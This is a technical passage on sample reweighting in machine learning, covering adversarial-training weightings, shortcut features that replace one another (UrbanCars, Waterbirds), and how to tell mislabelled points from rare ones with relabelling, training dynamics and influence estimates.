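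Under stronger attacks, there is little sign that either weighting helps. RobustBench lists three networks of the same design that trained with the same extra unlabelled images. Under AutoAttack, the one without such weights, by Carmon and colleagues, has a robust accuracy of 59.5%, GAIRAT has 59.6% and MART has 56.3%. Lee and colleagues' experiments, covered in the previous section, suggest the opposite approach, since robust accuracy rose when hard images had less influence. DWL-SAT, a newer method by Singh and colleagues, measures each image's distance to the boundary with the FAB attack instead of counting PGD steps, but a better measure of distance doesn't settle whether images near the boundary should get more weight.

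### When one shortcut replaces another

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in training but not in use, like the background in Waterbirds. Real photographs usually contain several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) tests what happens when a developer corrects for only one. In its UrbanCars dataset, the task is to tell city cars from country cars, and each picture has a background and a second object that usually match the type of car. Reducing a network's reliance on one of these shortcuts made it rely more on the other, and the same happened on ImageNet.

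*Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes a training set of 8,000 pictures, 95% of which have a background that matches the label. Matches outnumber mismatches 19 to 1, so giving the mismatched pictures a weight of 19 makes the background useless as a clue. If the object also matches the label in 95% of pictures, independently of the background, it still predicts the label 95% of the time after this correction. Training continues to reward the network for using the object, probably more than before because the background no longer helps to lower the loss. The problem is easy to miss because only about 20 of the 8,000 pictures would have both the wrong background and the wrong object.

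A test that divides pictures only by background would show an improvement but not the increased reliance on the object. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* criticises evaluations in general for checking that a network avoids the known shortcuts but not that it uses the right features. Li and colleagues propose training several last layers, each on images altered to break one kind of shortcut, and combining their outputs. The developer still has to know which kinds of shortcut to include.

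*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) links the effect to incomplete coverage of shortcuts. Developers can edit training images to break a suspected shortcut, for instance by replacing the background, but any set of edits covers only some of the shortcuts in real data. The paper also cites a proof that training data alone isn't always enough to identify a shortcut, because two causal models can fit the same data perfectly but imply that different features will still predict the label elsewhere.

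### Noise or a rare case?

Methods for noisy labels give points with a high loss less weight because their labels may be wrong, while methods for imbalanced data give them more weight because they may be rare. Ren and colleagues point out that these rules contradict each other, and a dataset can easily have both problems.

Suppose that 50 of the 950 majority points in the opening example have the wrong label, and that a first network errs only on those and the 50 minority points. JTT with a weight of 19 gives the mislabelled points a total weight of 950, more than the 900 of the correctly labelled majority points. If the inputs don't show which majority points are mislabelled, the second network gets the lowest weighted training error by giving majority inputs the wrong label. Deleting all 100 points that the first network got wrong avoids this but leaves no minority examples.

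The most direct solution is to have people relabel the hard points without seeing the original labels. A reviewer who judges 90% of them correctly would leave 5 mislabelled points and 45 minority points. At a weight of 19 each, the mislabelled points then have a total weight of only 95. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) ran such a check on labels that a program had flagged as likely errors in ten widely used test sets. Reviewers confirmed only about half of the flagged labels as wrong, so deleting all the flagged examples would have removed about as many correctly labelled examples as mislabelled ones. The check is less reliable for unusual cases that reviewers don't recognise, such as a rare breed or disease, and these are the ones a developer most wants to keep.

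Tracking how the network's answer on a point changes during training (its training dynamics) takes much less compute. Pleiss and colleagues (2020) measure how far the network's score for the given label exceeds its highest score for any other label, and average this margin over the whole training run. A mislabelled cat image among thousands of correctly labelled ones has a low average, because training on the others keeps raising the network's score for "cat". A rare image has fewer similar images working against its label, so the network can learn that label sooner. Removing the 13% of CIFAR-100's training images that this method flagged lowered the test error by 1.2 percentage points.

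This reasoning can fail when the network learns a shortcut. Thousands of images of land birds on land train the network to associate land backgrounds with land birds, so the training history of a water bird on land may look much like that of a mislabelled image. JTT's first network still misclassified 49 of the 56 water birds on land when its training stopped. A developer who deleted points on this basis could remove most of a group that the network already handles badly.

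Trial retraining directly tests how doubtful points affect the model. The developer trains once without them, once with them at normal weight and once with them at extra weight, then compares accuracy on clean validation data for each group. This works better for sets of points than for single ones, whose effects are usually too small to measure. The validation groups also need to be large enough. With 100 images and an accuracy of 85%, the standard error is about 3.6 points, so a gain of one or two points would be too small to detect. JTT's performance, for example, dropped sharply when the validation set shrank from 119 images to about 60.

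Influence estimates are a substitute that needs less computation, but they depend on what the developer measures. *DIVINE* (Bhatt, Chien and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with six points, including a correctly labelled outlier and a point deliberately given a wrong label. The outlier had the largest effect on the total loss, while the mislabelled point had the largest effect on the gap in accuracy between two groups. A developer who ranked the points only by their effect on the loss would therefore check the correctly labelled outlier before the mislabelled point.

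A developer can upweight hard points or remove other points that make them hard. To help water birds on land, for example, a developer can upweight them or remove some of the land birds on land that teach the network to use the background. Jain and colleagues' method, described in the previous section, uses removal. Its worst-group accuracy was 4.2 percentage points below Group DRO's on Waterbirds, 1.1 above on CelebA's hair task and 1.7 below on MultiNLI, so neither approach is clearly better. Group DRO needs many more group labels, but the removal method needs much more computation.
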